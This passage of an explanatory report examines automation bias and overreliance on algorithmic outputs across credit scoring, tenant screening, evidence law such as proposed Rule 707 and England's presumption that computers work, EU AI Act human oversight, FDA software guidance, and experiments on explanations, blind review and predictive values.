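SCHUFA says customers and companies now see the same score for the first time, but this applies only to companies that have adopted the new score. SCHUFA said around 25% of the companies that had used its older industry scores had done so, including 8 of its 100 largest customers, and it expected about half to have switched by the end of 2026. Banks generally have to notify their regulator and get its approval before switching.

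A customer can therefore look up a good new score and still be refused because of an old one, similar to what CK reported in Austria. According to UA.News' *Schufa to update old credit scores under new rules*, SCHUFA will keep some older scores until the end of 2028 at the latest. For older scores calculated from November 20, 2026, its free report will list the most important criteria and a measure of forecast quality, so customers should be able to find out more about the score a lender used.

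A German bank could previously grant an ordinary consumer loan if it had no serious doubts about repayment. Mittelstand Cafe's *Kreditwürdigkeitsprüfung nach CCD II* (2026) explains that repayment must now be likely, and that the bank must base its assessment on accurate information about income and spending. This should make it harder to rely on a credit agency's score alone. The law doesn't attach a number to "likely", but odds of 15 to 1 in favour of repayment certainly qualify in everyday language. A bank that refuses an applicant with those odds is probably protecting its profits, even if it tells the applicant that it was legally required to refuse.

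### Reasons for refusal in the United States

American law puts the main duty to explain a refusal on the lender. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require a lender that refuses an application to give the main specific reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. Under Regulation B, saying that the applicant's score was too low is not enough.

A lender can find the reasons for a refusal by comparing the applicant's points with the average for applicants who just pass. Suppose that average is 60 points for payment history and 40 for length of credit history. Someone who gets 55 and 15 falls 5 points short on the first and 25 on the second, so the main reason is length of credit history. The lender doesn't have to state in the notice how long a history would have been enough, so the notice can be less helpful than the kind of explanation the CJEU suggested.

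The Fair Credit Reporting Act, under which Ramirez sued TransUnion, also requires a lender that used a credit score to disclose the score and the main factors that lowered it. The lender must tell the applicant that the credit bureau did not make the decision and can't explain it. In OQ's case, SCHUFA made a similar argument, that the lender made the decision, and the court rejected it.

An advantage of the American approach is that applicants can get reasons without having to prove that a score influenced the lender. But the reasons explain why the score was low, not how likely the applicant was to repay. An applicant who reads "length of credit history" may learn what to improve, but not that most people with the same score would have repaid.

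The duty to give reasons still applies in 2026. The CFPB told lenders in 2022 and 2023 that this duty covers complex algorithms, so a lender can't excuse itself by saying it doesn't understand its own model. The agency has since withdrawn much of its guidance on other matters and reduced its enforcement, but it can't repeal a duty that Congress wrote into law. Its November 2025 proposal would narrow the discrimination rules in Regulation B but leave the requirement to give reasons in place.

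### Employers, insurers and landlords

Insurers, employers and landlords also use credit data, and the evidence for doing so is strongest in insurance. Car insurers in most American states use scores calculated from credit reports, but developers fit these scores to insurance claims instead of loan defaults. A 2007 Federal Trade Commission study found that these scores predict claims but couldn't establish why. California, Hawaii and Massachusetts don't let car insurers use the scores.

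The evidence for using credit reports in hiring is much weaker. With an applicant's permission, American employers can buy a version of the report that normally has no score. In 2010 a TransUnion official told Oregon legislators that the company had no research linking credit reports to job performance or fraud. Credit checks can also make it harder for people who missed payments after losing a job to find another one, and several states restrict the checks for that reason.

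When landlords screen tenants, the main question is how well a history of loans and credit cards predicts whether someone will pay rent. Mary Louis, a Massachusetts woman with a housing voucher, was refused a flat in 2021 because of a low score from the screening company SafeRent, although a previous landlord confirmed that she had paid her rent on time for years. She argued in a lawsuit that the score counted debts unrelated to renting and ignored the voucher, which would have covered much of the rent. SafeRent settled for about $2.3 million in 2024 without admitting fault. It also agreed to stop giving landlords scores for applicants with vouchers unless independent experts had validated the scores for such applicants.

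German landlords and energy companies also use credit scores. The German government was asked whether private agencies should have this influence. It replied in *Auskunfteien und ihre Folgen für Verbraucherinnen und Verbraucher* (2026) that demand for scores shows companies consider them suitable, and that reliable customers benefit too. Demand is weak evidence of accuracy, since TransUnion sold its terrorist alerts for years without showing that any were correct. The government also said it had no information on how many entries in credit agencies' files are wrong.

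Germany's new ban on using scores for other purposes probably won't stop landlords from using them, because the law permits scores for decisions about a contract, and a lease is a contract. An employment contract might qualify too, but the law requires evidence that the data help predict the specific behaviour in question, so an employer would need more than proof that the score predicts loan repayment.

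## Rules and working methods meant to prevent overreading

In most of these cases, somebody had warned users not to read too much into the output. Bamboo Health, TransUnion and the writer of Eric Loomis's presentence report all did so, but some users disregarded the warnings. Lawmakers, regulators and researchers have proposed stronger measures, but these usually take more time, and some make decisions worse when the instrument is right.

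### Why warnings often fail

A warning helps only if it reaches the person who makes the decision. The Cleveland detective's face-recognition report included a disclaimer, but he omitted the disclaimer from his warrant application, so the judge never saw it. People can easily copy a name or a number into the next document and leave out the caveats.

People who read a warning about a score may still not know how much to discount it, as with the cautions Wisconsin has required since the Loomis case. A warning also doesn't change what people expect to be blamed for, so a car salesman who fears a heavy fine still has a reason to turn the customer away.

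The students in Skitka's flight simulator often followed the aid's wrong instructions even though they knew it could fail. Training specifically about automation bias worked better in her experiment with 144 students, but it reduced only commission errors (following a wrong instruction), not omission errors (overlooking an event the aid missed). This is probably because a wrong instruction gives people something to check, while nothing prompts them to look for a missed event.

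### Proposed Rule 707 in American courts

Federal Rule of Evidence 702 requires a party that calls an expert to show the judge that the testimony will help the jury, rests on sufficient facts and a reliable method, and applies that method reliably to the case. This leaves a gap when a party offers a computer's conclusion without an expert. The law professor Jeffrey Bellin points out, in an abstract posted in *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (Solum, 2026), that no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit.

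In August 2025, the federal courts' Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules published proposed Rule 707 for comment. Under the rule, "machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert would have to meet the same standards as expert testimony (National Law Review, *Decoding Proposed Rule 707* (2025)). The committee's chair, Judge Jesse Furman, gives the example of a face-recognition result presented by a witness who "pressed the button" and has no idea how the system works (Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*).

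The committee's draft note to judges covers several of the problems in this report, including "function creep", the use of a process for purposes nobody intended. Under the note, judges should also consider whether anyone has validated the process in circumstances similar to the case. For example, a study using clear passport photos would be little help in judging the search that led to Robert Dillon's arrest, which used an officer's phone pictures of a screen.

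Of the 59 written comments received by the deadline, 3 supported the rule without reservation, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it. Many critics thought "machine-generated" was too broad. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) objected that the term, taken literally, covers a computer printout. Others feared that the rule would encourage parties to offer AI evidence without an expert. Andrea Roth, a law professor who advised the committee, replied that "the status quo already allows this", according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*.

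The main disagreement was whether courts need the rule yet. The Justice Department told the committee that the problem had not arisen and that judges can already demand an expert. Nicole Owens, a federal public defender, said that defenders were already seeing such evidence. She distinguished software that only copies the contents of a phone from an AI tool that does work that would normally require an expert, by searching the copy for patterns and inferring who is connected to whom.

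Her distinction seems more useful than any definition of "machine" because it turns on whether the output includes an inference. The committee's revised draft partly reflects this distinction. It covers "artificial intelligence", requires notice to the other side, and ordinarily requires an expert to explain to the judge how the system reliably produced the result. In exceptional circumstances, a judge could accept other proof, such as studies showing a low error rate.

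The rule would require a party to pay an expert and argue more before trial, even when the output is correct. This would also apply to defendants who wanted to use AI evidence of their own. Once the judge had admitted the output, the party could still present it to the jury without an expert, so the other side would have nobody to cross-examine. For that situation, the draft note suggests telling jurors that machine-generated evidence can be wrong, but this is another warning that doesn't include a number.

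In May 2026 the committee decided not to advance the rule. It reported this to its parent committee in June and planned further study with outside specialists. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) calculated that no version could take effect for more than three years. The specialists met the committee in Boston on October 15, but according to Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026), they struggled to separate AI-generated conclusions from ordinary uses of software. Overley's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (2026) reported that by November 3 officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project.

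Ontario may act sooner. Its civil rules committee has sent the province's attorney general a proposal that would make parties disclose the AI system, its training methods and the prompts they used, according to Legal 500's *New Civil Procedure Rules For AI-Generated Evidence Arriving Soon* (2026). The Toronto Lawyers' Association objected, much as the Justice Department had, that existing rules can already deal with such evidence.

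Rule 707 wouldn't have protected Dillon even if it had been in effect. It belongs to the Federal Rules of Evidence, which govern what a court may admit at trial, and Rule 1101 exempts applications for arrest and search warrants from those rules. This lets police act on tips and hearsay that no jury would hear, as they often must early in an investigation. The same exemption covers bail and sentencing, so a federal judge could still consider a risk score there. The Dillon and Loomis cases were also in state courts, which have their own rules.

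Rule 707 could apply to a face-recognition result that prosecutors presented at a federal trial, but Dillon's case never reached trial. Courts usually examine wrongful arrests afterwards, in lawsuits like the one in Kentucky.

### The English presumption that computers work

English criminal courts, by contrast, presume that a computer was operating correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary, as the UK government's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains. A 1984 law had required the party relying on a computer record to show that the computer was working properly. In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended replacing this requirement with the presumption, and Parliament repealed the requirement in 1999.

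The presumption saves a lot of time when nobody has reason to doubt a record, such as a list of phone calls. It failed badly in the Post Office prosecutions. Horizon, an accounting system made by Fujitsu, falsely showed money missing from post office branches. Lloyd reports in *Post Office scandal* that about 1,000 people were wrongly prosecuted. Some went to prison, and some killed themselves.

Because of the presumption, the people who ran the branches had to find evidence that Horizon was faulty, while the Post Office and Fujitsu held the records of its faults. Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, repeatedly asked for more data about Horizon before her trial. A jury convicted her of theft in 2010, and she went to prison while pregnant. The Court of Appeal quashed her conviction in 2021.

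It is also a statistical mistake to conclude that a shortfall is real because the computer usually works. Suppose 12,000 branches balance their accounts every week, and the software wrongly reports a shortfall once in every 10,000 balances. It is right 99.99% of the time, but it produces about 62 false shortfalls a year. If staff steal money in another 62 cases, half of the shortfalls are false. Prosecutors see only the branches with a shortfall, so the software's accuracy across all branches is weak evidence that any one of those shortfalls is real.

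The government opened a call for evidence on the presumption in January 2025 and proposed to treat software-generated evidence differently from text messages and social media posts. But according to the technology news site DIGIT, it also attributed the Post Office injustices to deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence, which a new rule could not prevent.

Because courts presumed that the computer was reliable, the Post Office didn't have to raise the subject unless a defendant did. A duty to present evidence of reliability would at least have given defendants something specific to challenge, although the government is right that a dishonest prosecutor could still have misled the court. How much the duty helped would also depend on what counted as proof, since a certificate that the computer was working can't rule out a bug that appears only in unusual transactions.

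In its response *Use of evidence generated by software* (2025), CILEX, the professional body for legal executives, expects that standard forms of proof would soon develop if courts stopped presuming that software worked correctly, and hopes that these would limit the burden over time. The *Probable Futures submission in response to call for evidence* argues that the presumption is outdated for software that deals in probabilities. A face-recognition system can work as designed and still return ten innocent people, so presuming that it worked correctly doesn't help a court decide whether it identified the right person.

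The call for evidence has closed, but the government has not published an outcome on its official page, and the presumption appears to still be in force.

### Human oversight in the EU

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret the output correctly and override it. Those people must also be able to "remain aware" of the tendency to rely too much on the output, which the Act calls automation bias. The systems the Act classes as high-risk include many used for credit scoring, predicting reoffending and identifying faces.

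The duties were due to start on August 2, 2026, but in 2026 EU lawmakers agreed to postpone them to December 2, 2027 for the uses above, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. So nobody can yet measure whether Article 14 works.

Existing evidence gives reasons to doubt these safeguards. Awareness of automation bias helped Skitka's students avoid one kind of error but not the other. Ben Green (2022) examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms and concluded that people mostly can't do what the policies expect. He warned that such policies can also make a flawed tool seem safe to use. A person who approves nearly every output still satisfies a rule that only requires a human in the process. The SCHUFA ruling partly avoids this problem because its test is how strongly the lender relied on the score.

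Article 14 also requires at least two competent people to separately verify any identification made by face recognition or a similar system that identifies people at a distance before anyone acts on it. But EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, border control and asylum if lawmakers consider it disproportionate. The waiver could remove the protection in cases like those of Dillon and Angela Lipps.

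### The FDA's guidance on decision-support software

In 2016 Congress exempted some software that advises health professionals from the FDA's medical device rules. One condition is that professionals can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so they don't have to rely primarily on the software.

In its 2022 guidance, the FDA interpreted the exemption narrowly, partly because of automation bias. The agency warned that people are more likely to over-rely on software when it gives a single answer or when they have little time.

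The latest version, from January 2026, is more permissive. The FDA says it doesn't intend to enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate, provided the software meets the other conditions. This lets useful tools reach hospitals without the cost and delay of an FDA review. But the FDA checks fewer accuracy claims before doctors start using the software, so doctors have to rely more on their own review.

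Doctors who can review the basis for a recommendation may not do so, as the flight-simulator experiments suggest, and they may miss a mistake if they do.

### Explanations shown with wrong advice

Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested whether explanations help clinicians catch a faulty AI model. They gave 457 hospital clinicians in the United States nine written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure and asked how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were. Some cases came without AI advice, some with predictions from a standard model, and some with predictions from a model the researchers had deliberately biased, for example to diagnose pneumonia because a patient was 80 or older.

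Half of the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw a heat map of the parts of the chest X-ray that had influenced the model. When the model was biased, the heat map highlighted irrelevant areas, so an attentive clinician could have noticed that something was wrong.

| Advice | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0% | 73.0% |
| Standard model | 75.9% | 77.4% |
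| Biased model | 61.7% | 63.9% |

Both groups share a single baseline accuracy of 73.0% without AI. The biased model lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11 percentage points. Heat-map explanations reduced that loss by only about 2 points, and the difference was not statistically significant. Clinicians who saw the heat maps were still much less accurate with the biased model than with no AI.

By these figures, showing a model's advice without explanations adds 2.9 points when the model works and subtracts 11.3 when it is biased, so the average effect is negative once more than about 20% of cases get biased advice. With explanations, the limit is about 33%, although the uncertainty is large. A heat map is easy to add and did no measurable harm here, but it shows which areas influenced the model's output without showing why, and other kinds of explanation might work better.

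### Deciding before seeing the advice

Another approach makes people commit to an answer before they see the machine's. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) asked 199 people to choose which ingredient to replace in pictured meals to reduce the carbohydrates. Some saw a simulated AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to decide first, wait for the suggestion or click to ask for it. Taken together, these three obstacles made people follow wrong suggestions less often, but did not eliminate the problem. People disliked them, and the benefit went mainly to those who enjoy effortful thinking.

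Fogliato and colleagues (2022) found a more serious drawback in a study of 19 veterinary radiologists. Those who recorded a provisional answer first agreed with the AI less often, whether its advice was right or wrong. They were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI. Committing to an answer seems to have made them more attached to it without making them better at telling good advice from bad.

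Deciding before seeing the machine's estimate can make a doctor's final estimate better or worse, depending on whether the doctor or the machine is more accurate. Suppose a doctor's estimates are typically off by 10 points and the machine's by 5, with unrelated errors. If she moves halfway towards the machine's estimate, she will typically be off by 5.6 points. If deciding first makes her move only 30% of the way, her typical error rises to 7.2 points. But if the machine is typically off by 20 points, the same change reduces her error from 11.2 points to 9.2.

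Deciding first also leaves a record of what the doctor thought before seeing the advice, so a hospital can later count how often she changed a right answer to a wrong one. Judge Horne had no such record and could only tell the court from memory that Loomis's sentence would have been the same without COMPAS.

### Hiding scores and shuffling lists

Fingerprint examiners, like police who use face recognition, often work from a ranked list of candidates. Dror and colleagues (2012) slipped 3,680 such lists, each with 15 prints, into the normal casework of 23 examiners and varied the position of the matching print. This is the experiment Stewart and Kukucka describe, in which examiners favoured the print at the top. Examiners made false identifications near the top even when the true match was further down, and how often they missed a true match depended on its position.

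A laboratory can remove this influence by hiding the scores and shuffling the list, but this takes longer. Suppose the software lists 15 prints, putting the true match first 80% of the time and otherwise at random among the other 14 places. An examiner who works down the ranked list will compare 2.5 prints on average to find the match, versus 8 in a shuffled list. When the match isn't on the list, which is when a false identification is most dangerous, a careful examiner has to compare all 15 prints either way, so shuffling adds no work.

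Hiding the scores also discards evidence, because a good algorithm's top candidate is more likely to be the right one. The laboratory can keep that evidence by revealing the score after the examiner has recorded a conclusion. Hiding scores may achieve less for face comparisons, since the scores in Stewart and Kukucka's own experiment didn't affect whom people chose.

### A second reviewer who doesn't know the first answer

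After the 2004 Madrid train bombings, an FBI computer search returned 20 possible matches for a fingerprint found on a bag of detonators. An examiner decided that it belonged to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. The colleagues who gave second and third opinions agreed, but they already knew the examiner's conclusion, so their agreement was much weaker corroboration than it seemed. The FBI held Mayfield for about two weeks before Spanish police matched the print to another man.

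A *blind* second reviewer doesn't know what the first one decided. Ulery and colleagues (2011) gave 169 fingerprint examiners about 100 pairs of prints each. The examiners wrongly declared a match in 0.1% of comparisons of prints from different people, and wrongly ruled one out in 7.5% of comparisons of prints from the same person. No two examiners made the same false match, so a blind second review would have caught every false match. It would also have caught most of the wrong exclusions.

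How a laboratory resolves disagreements between examiners matters as much as the review itself. If it reports a match only when both examiners find one, and their errors are unrelated, it will miss 14.4% of true matches, compared with 7.5% for one examiner. Sending disagreements to a third examiner avoids many of those misses but adds work. Two examiners looking at the same poor image may also make the same mistake. Checking where the suspect was at the time would provide better corroboration than another comparison of the images, which couldn't show, for example, that he was at work in another state.

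Article 14 requires two people to verify an identification "separately", but doesn't explicitly require that the second not know the first one's answer. A blind second review of every sepsis alert would take too long on a busy ward. Blind review suits decisions that can wait a day and would do serious harm if wrong, such as most arrests based on old video.

### Reporting a predictive value in place of a label

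The simplest change is to replace a label such as "high risk" or "match" with the positive predictive value. A report of a high-risk result from Natera's 22q11.2 test, for example, could state that about 1 in 4 such results is correct.

Doctors often get the predictive value wrong when they have to calculate it from the sensitivity and base rate. Hoffrage and Gigerenzer (1998) gave 48 doctors four diagnostic problems. The doctors found the right predictive value 10% of the time when the information came as percentages, and 46% of the time when it came as counts of people, like the examples of 1,000 patients in this report. Even with counts they got more than half of the answers wrong, so it is safer to print the predictive value.

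An experiment by Adam and colleagues (2022) suggests that wording affects decisions as well as understanding. They asked 438 clinicians and 516 other people whether to send medical help or the police to someone in a mental health crisis. A biased AI that recommended what to do led both groups to choose the police more often for African American and Muslim men. When the AI only flagged a risk of violence, their decisions were as unbiased as those made without the AI. The researchers didn't test wording that gave a predictive value, and milder wording could also weaken the effect of good advice.

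Someone also has to know the predictive value. Hospitals would need to measure it for their own patients and update it when the patient population or the software changed. For a face-recognition search, the predictive value depends on the size of the database and the chance that the culprit is in it, which police usually don't know. A wrong figure could mislead people more than a vague label because it looks exact.

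Even a correct figure can delay urgent care. In the two Houston hospitals, about 1 in 13 sepsis alerts came in the six hours before sepsis began. A nurse who reads "1 in 13" may leave the alert until the end of her round, and the delay could be fatal if the patient has sepsis. The hospital could reduce that risk by printing the next step beside the figure: "About 1 in 13 patients with this alert develops sepsis within six hours. Examine the patient now."
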